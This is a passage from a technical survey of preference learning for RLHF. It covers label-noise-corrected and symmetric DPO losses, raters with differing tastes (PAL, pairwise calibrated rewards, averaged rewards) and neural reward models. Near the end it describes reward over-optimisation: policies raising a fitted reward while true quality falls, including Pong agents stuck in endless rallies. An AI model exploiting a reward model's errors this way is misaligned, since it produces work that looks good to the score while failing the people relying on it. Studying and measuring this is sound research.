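L(m) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

It gives the recorded answer a weight of 1 − ε and subtracts ε times the loss of the opposite answer. Suppose the true answer has margin m. The record is correct with probability 1 − ε and reversed with probability ε, so the average of the numerator is

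(1 − ε)[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] + ε[(1 − ε) ℓ(−m) − ε ℓ(m)].

The terms in ℓ(−m) cancel, which leaves [(1 − ε)² − ε²] ℓ(m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m). Dividing by 1 − 2ε gives the clean loss ℓ(m).

The formula becomes simpler because ℓ(−m) = ℓ(m) + m:

L(m) = ℓ(m) − [ε / (1 − 2ε)] m.

The correction is linear in the margin, so fitting a linear reward is still a convex problem. It increases every answer's pull on the fit by the same constant, 0.33 for ε = 20% and 2 for ε = 40%. Reversed answers therefore pull harder in the wrong direction, but correct answers outnumber them.

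The corrected loss is noisier than the ordinary one. According to Chowdhury and colleagues' bounds, the method needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels. This is 1.6 times as many when 10% of labels are flipped, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

### When the corrected loss has no minimum

The logistic loss never falls below zero, but the corrected loss falls without limit as the margin grows. For a single pair, setting the derivative to zero gives

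σ(m) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε),

which undoes the effect of the flips on the recorded share. If q is 1 − ε or more, the right-hand side is at least 1 and no finite margin satisfies the equation.

Small samples often leave the corrected fit without a finite solution. Suppose ten people compare two options whose true rewards differ by 2, with a flip rate of ε = 20%. The corrected fit has no finite solution if eight or more of the recorded answers favor the better option, which happens 46% of the time. The ordinary fit fails only if all ten do, which happens 4% of the time. Contradictory answers normally stop the weights from growing, but the correction treats those answers as flips, so the weights need a penalty or limit instead. Chowdhury and colleagues' theory assumes such a limit.

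Guessing ε too high has a similar effect. If the true rate is 20%, a large sample gives these estimates:

| Assumed ε | True difference of 1 | True difference of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 3.10 |
| 30% | 1.71 | unbounded |

If the flip rate is uncertain, it is safer to guess low, because an underestimate still removes part of the bias, while an overestimate can do more damage than no correction.

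An older heuristic, conservative DPO, adds the loss of the opposite answer instead of subtracting it. Its loss, ℓ(m) + εm, shrinks the margins further, which discourages overconfidence but worsens the bias from flips. In the example with ε = 20%, the true difference is 2 but the estimate is 0.56.

Maximising the probability of the recorded answers under the flip model gives another loss, −log(ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(m)). Chowdhury and colleagues correctly object that its average over flips differs from the clean loss. With enough data, however, the true margin for each pair still minimises the average loss, because the predicted share equals the recorded share there. A stronger objection is that the loss is not convex. It levels off in both directions, which only a constant convex function can do.

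### Film reviews with 40% of labels reversed

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the correction by training GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1, with 40% of the labels reversed at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with the corrected loss, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with conservative DPO. DPO with clean labels also reached 0.99. When they instead trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, the correction raised the average reward from 0.78 to 0.94.

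This test favours the corrected method, because the labels were flipped exactly as the method assumes. Some of the gain may also come from larger training steps. All margins start at zero, where the corrected pull is 2.5 and DPO's is 0.5, so the corrected method at first moves in the same direction as DPO but five times as fast, unless the optimiser rescales its steps.

The flip rate in Anthropic's dialogue data was unknown, so Chowdhury and colleagues tried 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and 10% gave the best accuracy on test comparisons. With that setting, the win rate of Llama-2 7B rose by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. They report no error bars for these figures, and DPO had no comparable setting to tune.

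### Losses that need no flip rate

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to know ε by using *symmetric* losses, for which ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K at every margin m. Examples are the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(m)), which falls from 1 to 0 as the margin grows, and the ramp loss, a straight slope cut off at 1 and 0.

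With such a loss, the average over flips is

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK.

Flips therefore multiply the average loss of every candidate reward by the same positive number and add the same constant. Ranking the candidates by average loss gives the same order on flipped answers as on clean ones, so the best reward is the same whatever ε is.

This protects the ranking of the options but not the size of the differences. If 60% of people prefer one of two options, the average loss is 0.2 ℓ(m) plus a constant, and the sigmoid loss is lowest at an infinite margin. The minimum is also at an infinite margin if 90% prefer it. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that symmetric losses cannot recover exact rewards, but prove that a correct ranking is enough for RLHF to improve on the starting model. They do not prove that it leads to the best model, which also depends on how large the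 differences are.

They also claim protection when the flip rate depends on which response comes first. This holds if the order is random, because every pair then has the same average flip rate. It does not hold in general for their own example, an annotator who favours GPT-4 over GPT-3 regardless of quality. Suppose this annotator makes no mistakes when GPT-4's response is better and errs half the time when it is worse. With a symmetric loss, the errors cancel all the information from pairs where GPT-4's response is worse, so only the pairs where it is better contribute to the fit.

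### Why convexity forces a straight line

The sigmoid and ramp losses are not convex because they are symmetric but not linear. If a symmetric loss ℓ is convex, then ℓ(−m) is also convex, so ℓ(m) = K − ℓ(−m), where K is a constant, is concave. Since ℓ is then both convex and concave, it must be a straight line.

A linear loss that decreases as the margin m grows has no lower bound, so a loss with this protection cannot be both convex and bounded below. Multiplied by 1 − 2ε, the corrected loss is (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) − εm, which also approaches a decreasing straight line, −m/2, as ε nears one half.

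van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, proposed the straight-line loss 1 − m for ordinary classification. They called it the *unhinged loss*, because it is the hinge loss without the flat part. For a linear reward with a limit on the length of the weights, the solution is simply the average difference between preferred and rejected options, scaled to the permitted length. Flips shorten this average but on average do not turn it.

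They also prove that strong regularisation makes most standard convex methods robust to randomly flipped labels. A heavy penalty keeps every margin m near zero, where the logistic loss is almost the straight line 0.69 − m/2.

### What Long and Servedio proved

Researchers often cite a 2010 theorem by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio as proof that convex losses cannot cope with random flips. Long and Servedio (2021), in *The perils of being unhinged*, restate its conditions. The loss must be convex and never rise with the margin, its derivative must be continuous and negative at zero, and the loss must approach zero as the margin grows. For any such loss and any flip rate between 0 and one half, there is a data set of just three distinct points in the plane with two properties:

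- Some weights classify every clean example correctly, with room to spare.
- Any weights that minimise the average loss on the flipped data misclassify exactly half of the clean examples.

The theorem covers the logistic loss but not the hinge loss, whose slope jumps at 1, or the corrected and unhinged losses, which can be negative. It also assumes no penalty on the weights. The data set depends on the loss and the flip rate, so the theorem does not imply that convex losses fail on typical data. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects later descriptions of the result, many of which leave out these conditions. One is the claim that random noise "defeats all convex potential boosters".

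A similar failure is easy to construct with comparisons. Suppose a quarter of the answers have the difference (1, 0), a quarter have (0.05, 0.25) and half have (0.05, −0.05). Weights of (1, 0) give every answer a positive margin. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the logistic fit gives weights of about (1.64, 2.60). The margins on the true answers are then 1.64, 0.73 and −0.05, so the fitted model gets the last group, half of the answers, wrong.

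The flipped copies of (1, 0) cause the problem. With clean labels, the first weight could grow until even a difference of 0.05 gave a large margin. With flips, increasing it makes the loss on the flipped copies very large, so it stops at 1.64. The fit then raises the second weight, which increases the margin for each answer with (0.05, 0.25) five times as much as it reduces the margin for each with (0.05, −0.05). *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) gives a similar explanation and proposes a non-convex loss to fix the problem.

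The unhinged loss gets this example right, with weights proportional to (1.15, 0.15). But Long and Servedio show that it can fail even without flips. In one case of their example, a quarter of the answers have the difference (1, 0), a quarter have about (0.05, 1) and half have (0.05, −0.1). Weights of (1, 0) again fit every answer, but the average difference points along (1.15, 0.80), and weights in that direction rank the last group wrongly. The unhinged loss is robust here only in the sense that flips cannot make it worse. With the right ε, enough data and a generous limit on the weights, the corrected loss would get both examples right.

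### Digits and dialogues

Nishimori and colleagues first compared the losses on pairs of handwritten digits. A digit's value was its true reward, so a 7 beat a 6 with probability 73%. A neural network learned a reward from 10,000 pairs, some of them with flipped labels. The table shows how often it scored the larger digit higher in new pairs, averaged over five runs:

| Labels flipped | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
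|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 89.4% | 77.7% | 92.2% | 91.2% |
| 10% | 80.8% | 81.2% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 86.8% | 85.6% |
| 30% | 66.2% | 66.5% | 70.0% | 82.2% | 80.9% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 57.6% | 61.6% | 70.8% | 68.8% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered the unhinged loss's score by less than four points, but that score started 12 points below the logistic loss's. The ramp and sigmoid losses scored higher than both at every flip rate. They may have led even without flips because about 9% of the answers already favoured the smaller digit by chance. The symmetric losses' scores also fell as labels were flipped, because the theory concerns averages over unlimited data.

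Under the sigmoid loss, answers that fit badly have almost no effect on the estimate. At a margin of −5, the gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.007, compared with 0.99 under the logistic loss. This helps once the fit is roughly right, but if the fit starts out badly wrong, correct answers can also have almost no effect.

Nishimori and colleagues then trained Llama-3.2 3B on 20,000 comparisons from each of two data sets: Anthropic's dialogues and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's responses were more helpful than reference responses:

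| Loss | Dialogues, no flips | 20% | 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| Corrected DPO | 84.4% | 81.6% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| Ramp | 85.5% | 85.1% | 79.7% | 61.2% | 62.1% | 59.5% |
| Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

The sigmoid loss beat DPO in every column, but the ten random seeds behind each figure varied only the generated responses, so they do not show how much retraining the models would change the results. ROPO, an earlier loss that mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses, did about as well as the sigmoid loss on the dialogues.

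Corrected DPO did no better than DPO, even though it received the true rate of added flips. This may not be a fair test, because the paper's appendix prints the corrected loss with a plus sign where Chowdhury and colleagues have a minus, which turns it into a rescaled conservative DPO. The appendix also prints conservative DPO with its weights swapped, which would train the model towards rejected responses when there are no flips. Conservative DPO scored 84.3% with no flips, so at least one of the formulas is probably a misprint, and the code may have been correct for both.

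The corrected loss may also perform much like the logistic loss. If margins stay close to zero during a single pass through the data, both losses are nearly linear and differ mainly in step size.

### How well separated the answers are

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* studies this early stage of training theoretically. In its model, prompts fall into two clusters on a sphere, one where the first of two possible answers is correct and one where the second is, and random flips reverse a share ε of the labels. The paper proves that the error on new prompts stays exponentially small if the clusters are tight and far enough apart and ε is below one half by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of examples. For looser clusters, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in Chowdhury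 and colleagues' bound.

The experiments used Llama-3.1 8B and statements about an AI system's behaviour. The model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were 18.3 units apart for willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals made without communication) and 5.1 apart for a desire to remove safety precautions. As the flip rate rose from 0 to 50%, accuracy stayed stable up to higher flip rates for the first behaviour but soon began to decline steadily for the second. DPO, SLiC and a squared-error loss showed a similar pattern. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements more widely and was more robust, while a smaller model was less robust.

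The paper suggests measuring this separation before training and using a noise-aware method if the separation is small. Measuring it takes little effort, but the theory covers a choice between two fixed answers, which is much simpler than comparing long responses.

### Real mistakes are not uniform

People make more mistakes when options are close, and Nishimori and colleagues list this as a limitation of their analysis. In the study of repeated chatbot comparisons described earlier, the repeat rates were 74% for "much better" and 59% for "slightly better". If errors are independent and equally likely on both occasions, these rates imply error rates of about 15% and 29%.

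A single correction at the average rate, 22%, would be wrong for both groups. If everyone would choose the same option when they made no mistakes, the recorded share would be 85% for the clear pairs and 71% for the close pairs. The correction turns the 85% into an impossible 113%, which pushes the margin towards infinity, and the 71% into 88%, which is too low.

Symmetric losses are more robust when flip rates vary between pairs. Each pair's contribution is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, where ε is that pair's flip rate, so the correct order still has the lower expected loss for every pair as long as every rate is below one half. Close pairs, which are flipped more often, count for less. The best reward overall can still change if no available reward ranks every pair correctly.

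It is also unclear whether inconsistent answers on close pairs are errors, since the Bradley–Terry model already predicts them. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* includes the same stochastic noise as the R3M robot experiments. This noise only scales the rewards down, and correcting for uniform flips would distort the fit to answers that contain it. Only mistakes on very easy questions clearly indicate flips, so a designer could estimate ε by including some questions with obvious answers.

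### Graded answers

Asking people how much better one option is gives the estimator direct information about how close the two options are. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fit a reward to labels from −3 ("significantly worse") to +3 ("significantly better"). They divide the scale of reward differences into seven intervals, one per label, and learn the boundaries together with the reward. For a reward difference s, the probability of the label whose interval runs from a to b is σ(b − s) − σ(a − s). As with ordinary comparisons, the scale can grow without limit when the reward fits every label, so they penalise large boundaries.

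They tested the method by corrupting training labels in two ways. One moved a label up or down by one grade, and the other replaced it with a random grade. These are the average scores on RewardBench for a reward model based on Llama-3.1 8B:

| Share of labels corrupted | Moved by one grade | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | 0.843 |
| 25% | 0.828 | 0.804 |
| 50% | 0.829 | 0.757 |
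| 75% | 0.808 | 0.722 |
| 100% | 0.846 | 0.532 |

The first kind of noise, which moves a label by one grade, did almost no harm even when it affected every label. This is a much milder test than flipping labels, because a one-grade move never reverses a preference. At worst, it turns "slightly better" into a tie or a tie into "slightly better".

Three of the seven grades favour the other option, so randomly replacing 25% of the labels reverses about 11% of the preferences. At this level, the score was almost the same as with clean labels on a second benchmark, RM-Bench (0.655 against 0.654), but fell by four points on RewardBench, although Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance matches the clean result. They did not train an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the same corrupted labels, so the experiment does not show whether grades make a reward model more resistant to noise.

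## Raters who want different things: one ideal point or several

Corrections for flipped labels assume that everyone would agree if nobody made mistakes. But people who want different things can contradict each other while answering perfectly. Suppose three raters rank three options:

| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Each option wins three of its six comparisons, so a single Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters split two to one. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not change this.

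No outlier method can repair the fit. All nine margins are zero, so every answer fits equally well, and R3M would give an error term either to all of them or to none. An estimator has to discard at least four of the nine answers to leave a consistent ranking, and with four the result is one rater's own ranking, which the data give no reason to prefer over the other two. A correction for random flips would treat the minority answers as partly mistaken and enlarge each majority, but the majorities would still form a cycle.

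The contradiction disappears if the estimator's data include who gave each answer. If A, B and C are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, an ideal point near A, on the side towards B, gives the first rater's ranking, and similar points near B and C give the other two. A single shared ideal point again fits best at the centre of the triangle, where the options tie. The example needs at least two features because each option is some rater's last choice, and on a line the middle option can never be anyone's last choice.

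### Disagreement that looks like noise

Disagreement between raters can distort a fit even when their preferences contain no cycle. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that when people follow different Bradley–Terry models, a single one generally cannot describe the whole group.

Suppose half the raters are indifferent between a, b and c. For the other half, a's reward is 4 higher than b's, and b's is 4 higher than c's. About 74% of all answers favor a over b, and 74% favor b over c. A Bradley–Terry model would predict from these figures that 89% favor a over c. The true figure is 75%, because the indifferent half still splits evenly.

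The percentages would be the same if everyone had identical tastes and 25% of their answers were reversed at random. We therefore can't tell disagreement from mistakes using anonymous answers, but we can by asking each person the same question twice. Suppose everyone compares a and b twice and the errors are independent. If each person has a 74% chance of choosing a, about 55% will choose it both times. If half are indifferent and half are almost certain to choose a, about 61% will.

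### Learning the distance as well as the ideal point

Giving each person an ideal point still leaves open how to measure distance. Ordinary distance gives every feature the same importance and doesn't let features interact. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, give the example of a shoe buyer whose preferred material depends on the price. They replace ordinary squared distance with

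(x − u)ᵀM(x − u),

where u is the ideal point and M is a positive definite matrix. The diagonal entries of M set how much each feature matters, and the others let features interact.

If someone prefers a to b, the margin is the cost of b minus the cost of a. The term uᵀMu cancels, as it did in the half-space derivation for apples, which leaves

margin = bᵀMb − aᵀMa − 2(b − a)ᵀMu.

Both M and u are unknown, so their product makes the problem non-convex as written. Xu and Davenport eliminate u algebraically, solve a convex program for M and the distances, and then calculate u. They can also alternate between updating M and u to refine the estimates. Canal and colleagues (2022) use a simpler substitution, v = −2Mu. The margin is then linear in M and v, so the logistic and hinge losses are jointly convex in them. This works for any number of people who share M but have their own v.

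Sharing M across people reduces the number of questions each person has to answer. With 10 features, M has 55 distinct entries and v has 10, so one person alone would have to supply 65 numbers. If 100 people share M and each has their own v, there are 1,055 unknowns, or fewer than 11 per person. This count assumes that people report exactly how much they prefer one option to the other. Just choosing an option gives less information.

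The number of answers per person cannot fall much further, however. Wang and colleagues proved that if nobody answers more questions than there are features, the answers generally provide no information about M. This is because, after the substitution, d answers from one rater give at most d linear equations for the d entries of v, where d is the number of features, and these equations generally have a solution whatever M is. Language models often represent text with thousands of features, so each rater would have to answer thousands of questions.

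Wang and colleagues also find an exception when the options fall into categories that each vary in only a few ways. The estimator can then learn the distance within a category from a few answers per person, even when the person's ideal point lies outside that category, and combine these partial distances into the full M. With 100 features, M has 5,050 distinct entries, and a category that varies in five ways supplies at most 15 of them, so the method needs at least 337 categories. Wang and colleagues tested it on synthetic data.

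### PAL: mixtures of a few shared ideal points

Another way to ask fewer questions is to assume that people's tastes are combinations of a few common ones. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea and the ideal-point model to language and image models. The conference version (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) added theory and larger experiments.

A neural network f places a prompt c and an answer x in a space. K shared ideal points p₁, …, p_K, called prototypes, represent typical tastes, and rater i has the ideal point

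aᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + … + wᵢ_K p_K,

where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. In the version called PAL-A, the score of an answer is

‖f(x, c) − f(aᵢ)‖².

Chen and colleagues call this a reward, but a lower score is better, so it is a cost in the usual sense. In PAL-B, the ideal depends on the prompt. Each prototype is a function gₖ that turns a prompt into a direction, and the score is

f(x)·(wᵢ₁g₁(c) + … + wᵢ_K g_K(c)).

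This is a weighted average of K shared rewards, up to a change of sign that f can absorb. Training adjusts f, the prototypes and every rater's weights together. All the raters' answers shape f and the prototypes, while a rater's weights depend directly only on that rater's own answers.

This joint problem is not convex, even if f is fixed. If we swap the prototypes in a good two-prototype solution and swap every rater's weights to match, the predictions stay the same, so the new solution is equally good. Halfway between the two solutions, the prototypes coincide and all raters have the same ideal point. If the loss were convex, this halfway solution would fit at least as well as the other two, but it cannot when raters really disagree. The formulation by Canal and colleagues avoids this problem by giving each rater a separate v, but it then needs many answers from each rater.

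Adding a new rater is much easier. The network and prototypes stay fixed, and in PAL-B the margin is linear in the new rater's weights, so fitting those weights with the logistic loss is a convex program. With two prototypes, there is only one number to fit.

The mixture also limits what PAL can represent. Suppose one prototype favours long summaries and the other short ones. Neither PAL-A nor PAL-B can describe a new rater who cares only about tone. PAL-A can place someone who likes medium-length summaries between the prototypes, at least if f preserves that order. In PAL-B, an even mixture of two opposite rewards is zero for every summary, which describes someone indifferent to length.

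### Invented disagreements and real ones

The main language experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and ten raters. Chen and colleagues used a version of the data that replaces the raters' real choices with invented ones, so that a majority always prefers the longer summary and a minority the shorter. They then did the same for 31 new raters and fitted each one's weights to ten answers. The comparison methods were DPO and P-DPO, an earlier personalised version of it. The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred summary:

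| Method | Raters in the training data | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| P-DPO | 91.0% | 55.3% |
| PAL-B, one prototype | 60.0% | – |
| PAL-B, two prototypes, frozen language model | 79.5% | 74.7% |
| PAL-B, two prototypes | 92.8% | 91.6% |

Adding the second prototype raised accuracy from 60% to 93%. For new raters, accuracy rose only from 91.7% after 20 answers to 92.0% after 100. In a simulation with five prototypes, PAL needed about 40 answers from new raters to predict their choices roughly as well as those of raters in the training data.

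The comparison on new raters is less impressive than it looks. P-DPO treats every new rater as average, so it doesn't use the ten answers that PAL receives. The task is also very easy to personalise, because a single answer reveals whether a rater prefers long or short summaries.

In theory, the number of answers a new rater must give grows in proportion to K, the number of prototypes, rather than D, the number of features. The proof covers PAL-A with a linear f and requires at least on the order of D² raters in the training data. With 100 features, that would be about 10,000 raters, while the summary experiment had ten.

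With real choices, by contrast, adding prototypes barely changed accuracy. In the 2024 preprint, Chen and colleagues trained a small PAL-A model on the original answers of the ten most active raters. Its accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Accuracy was low throughout, so the features may have been too weak to detect differences in taste. These raters also had little freedom to disagree, because they followed a rubric and the researchers who collected the data dismissed those who did not meet their standards.

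The image experiments show the same contrast. In Pick-a-Pic, a set of human choices between generated images, more than one person judged 12,487 of the training pairs, and they disagreed on only 701. PAL-B predicted 70.5% of new choices correctly, compared with 68.0% for the reward model PickScore, while training far fewer parameters. But PAL with only one prototype also beat PickScore, so the gain did not come from representing different tastes. When Chen and colleagues added red or blue filters to the images and invented two groups of raters, one preferring each colour, PAL reached 95.2% accuracy and a model with a single shared taste reached 75.4%.

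These results show that PAL can separate groups with opposite tastes, but not that ordinary preference data contain such groups. Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about the data and call for collection methods that let people disagree.

### A set of rewards that matches the vote

PAL requires data showing which answers came from the same person. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) avoid this requirement in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*. They also doubt that people belong to stable groups, since preferences change with context and people with the same recorded traits can disagree sharply.

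The method needs several people to judge each pair. It fits a small set of reward functions with weights that sum to 1. The set is *pairwise calibrated* if, for each pair, the total weight of the reward functions that score an option higher equals the share of people who prefer that option. The error is the average squared difference between that weight and that share.

In the example with A, B and C, three equally weighted rewards, one for each rater's ranking, match every two-to-one vote exactly. A single reward that ranks A first, B second and C third predicts that 100% of raters prefer A to B, B to C and A to C. The true shares are 67%, 67% and 33%, so its mean squared error is 0.22.

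The set can be small even when the population is large. If we draw k people at random and use their rewards, the expected squared error on a pair is p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true share, which is at most 1/(4k). Some set of 25 rewards therefore has an average squared error of at most 0.01. Finding a perfect set is NP-hard, even for a single prompt with known vote shares.

Halpern and colleagues use a heuristic instead. They fit one reward to the vote shares, fit the next to the remaining error, and adjust the weights after each addition. They trained up to eight rewards on each of four data sets, starting from Llama-3 8B. On new prompts, two to four rewards together had a lower error than the best possible single reward, and the improvement tapered off at around six.

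This benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds, because it assumes a single reward always predicts a unanimous vote. Two rewards that contradict each other on every pair would predict an even split everywhere, which beats the benchmark whenever the average majority is below 75%. The average was 63% in one data set and 74% in another, so a low error there does not show that the rewards represent real points of view. The result on Reddit summaries, where the average majority was 84%, is stronger evidence. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward can also predict a 63% vote, but training a language model on it would still optimize a single objective.

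A set of rewards might include one that represents extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that one can remove rewards that disagree with the population unusually often while keeping the set approximately calibrated. The guarantee is weak for real data. With a calibration error of 0.01 and their parameter β set to 5, a reward counts as an outlier only if its rate of disagreement exceeds 60% plus five times the lowest possible rate. The lowest possible rate in these data sets is at least 16%, which puts the threshold at 140% or more, so no reward could qualify.

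Matching the votes also does not show who wants what. If half the population ranks A, B, C and half ranks C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half ranks B, A, C and half ranks C, A, B. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the people in the second. Pairwise comparisons cannot distinguish these cases unless answers from the same person are linked, so Halpern and colleagues suggest asking people to choose from larger sets.

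### The case for one averaged reward

A developer may still need a single model for everyone, because the system may not know who is using it, or because a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than personal taste. Shirali and colleagues argue that such a model should maximise the average of people's rewards.

Their main reason is that the zero point of each person's scale is arbitrary. Suppose one person gives X a reward of 4 and Y a reward of 1, while another gives X a reward of 0 and Y a reward of 2. A rule that maximizes the worst-off person's reward chooses Y, because the lowest reward is 1 for Y and 0 for X. Adding 5 to both of the second person's rewards changes none of that person's answers, but the rule now chooses X. X has the higher average in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's rewards avoid this problem,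 and equal weights are the natural default.

Averaging rewards can also break a cycle, because the average reflects how strongly people feel. If each of the three original raters gives rewards of 2, 1 and 0 to their first, second and third choices, the averages tie. If the first rater gives A a reward of 5 instead, A wins with an average of 2, while B and C each average 1. But the Bradley–Terry model estimates strength of preference from consistency, so a rater who always gives the same answer counts for more than one whose answers vary, even if the second cares more about the outcome.

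An ordinary Bradley–Terry or DPO fit does not generally maximise this average. With enough data, it ranks options by *Borda count*, the chance that a random person prefers an option to a random alternative from the data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) therefore describes preference learning as an implicit voting rule that developers may adopt without intending to.

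Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of reader:

| Reader | Short summary | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average reward but wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so DPO ranks it first. Shirali and colleagues count this ranking as a failure. One could also defend the medium summary as a compromise, since a short or long summary gives two of the three types no reward.

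Borda count's dependence on which alternatives the data include is harder to defend. In another of their examples, raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. They also estimated rewards from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top option for 136.

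Anonymous comparisons are not enough to learn the average. If each record links two answers from the same person, a model can estimate how much people's choice probabilities vary, as in the repeated question about a and b, and use this to correct DPO approximately. An exact method asks one person of each type about every pair and keeps only unanimous answers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds that everyone chooses a instead of b, given that they all agree, are

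exp(sum over types of r(a) − r(b)),

which depends only on the sum of the differences, and so on the average. This can waste almost all the data. In the summary example, the three types would agree about short and long summaries only 1.8% of the time. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss that trains the model directly and reliably finds the best policy has to discard the answers on which people disagree.

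The researchers tested the exact method on chatbot dialogues with three types of simulated rater, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. Ordinary reward learning agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and the exact method agreed on 93.9%. Ordinary DPO agreed on 67.4%, and the exact version of DPO on 71.7%. To get a unanimous answer for every training pair, the researchers repeatedly sampled the simulated raters until they agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

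The ordinary fit therefore came fairly close to the average despite ignoring the disagreement. The two are closest when nobody has strong preferences, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so averaging people's choice probabilities is almost the same as averaging their rewards. When preferences are stronger, Shirali and colleagues suggest fitting a separate reward for each type of rater, averaging these rewards, and using the result to relabel the comparisons for DPO. This method uses all the answers, including those on which people disagree, but it requires enough information about the raters to learn each type's reward.

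## Neural reward models under strong optimisation

Linear rewards and ideal points depend on someone choosing good features. Nobody knows which features describe good play in a video game shown as raw pixels, so Christiano and colleagues used one neural network for the reward and another for the policy. Later work on RLHF followed the approach in their 2017 study.

### Comparing clips while the system learns

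Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy acted in a game or simulation, and reinforcement learning adjusted it to increase the total predicted reward.
2. The system took pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and asked a person which was better.
3. The reward network trained on all the answers collected so far.

Raters needed three to five seconds per comparison. The fit allowed for 10% random answers. The researchers usually trained three reward networks, each on a different random sample of the answers, then put their outputs on a common scale and averaged them. Raters compared the pairs on which the networks disagreed most, though in some tasks random pairs worked better.

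On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons gave results close to training on the true reward. Human answers were usually a little less useful than error-free synthetic ones. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, because raters were told to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which helped it learn.

Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each, were more mixed. The system never got past the first level of Qbert, where short clips are hard to judge. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than the same kind of agent trained on the true score, because raters rewarded any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human answers comes from a single run, so small differences mean little.

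The timing of the comparisons mattered. When Christiano and colleagues collected them all at the start of training, the policy later moved on to behaviour that they did not cover. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

### What a neural network gives up

Without convexity, training a network can lead to different solutions depending on its initial weights. This is probably the less serious problem, since large networks usually fit their training data well.

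A bigger problem is that two networks can agree on all the recorded clips and still give very different scores to behaviour unlike any of them. By contrast, if a linear reward is the right model and the comparisons vary every feature, the answers determine the weights and therefore the score of every possible option. The set of linear rewards that fit the answers also has a simple description, so an estimator can find its centre or its worst case, but nobody knows how to compute the corresponding set for a large network.

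The search for the best behaviour is not convex either, and a better search can produce worse behaviour by finding cases where the network's predicted reward is too high. Outlier terms and corrected losses protect the fit against bad answers, but they add no information about behaviour that nobody has compared.

### When the score rises and quality falls

*Over-optimisation* occurs when further training raises the fitted reward but lowers true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

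They measured the amount of optimisation by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which describes how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the starting model's. One way to optimise is *best-of-n*, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. Its KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

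R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

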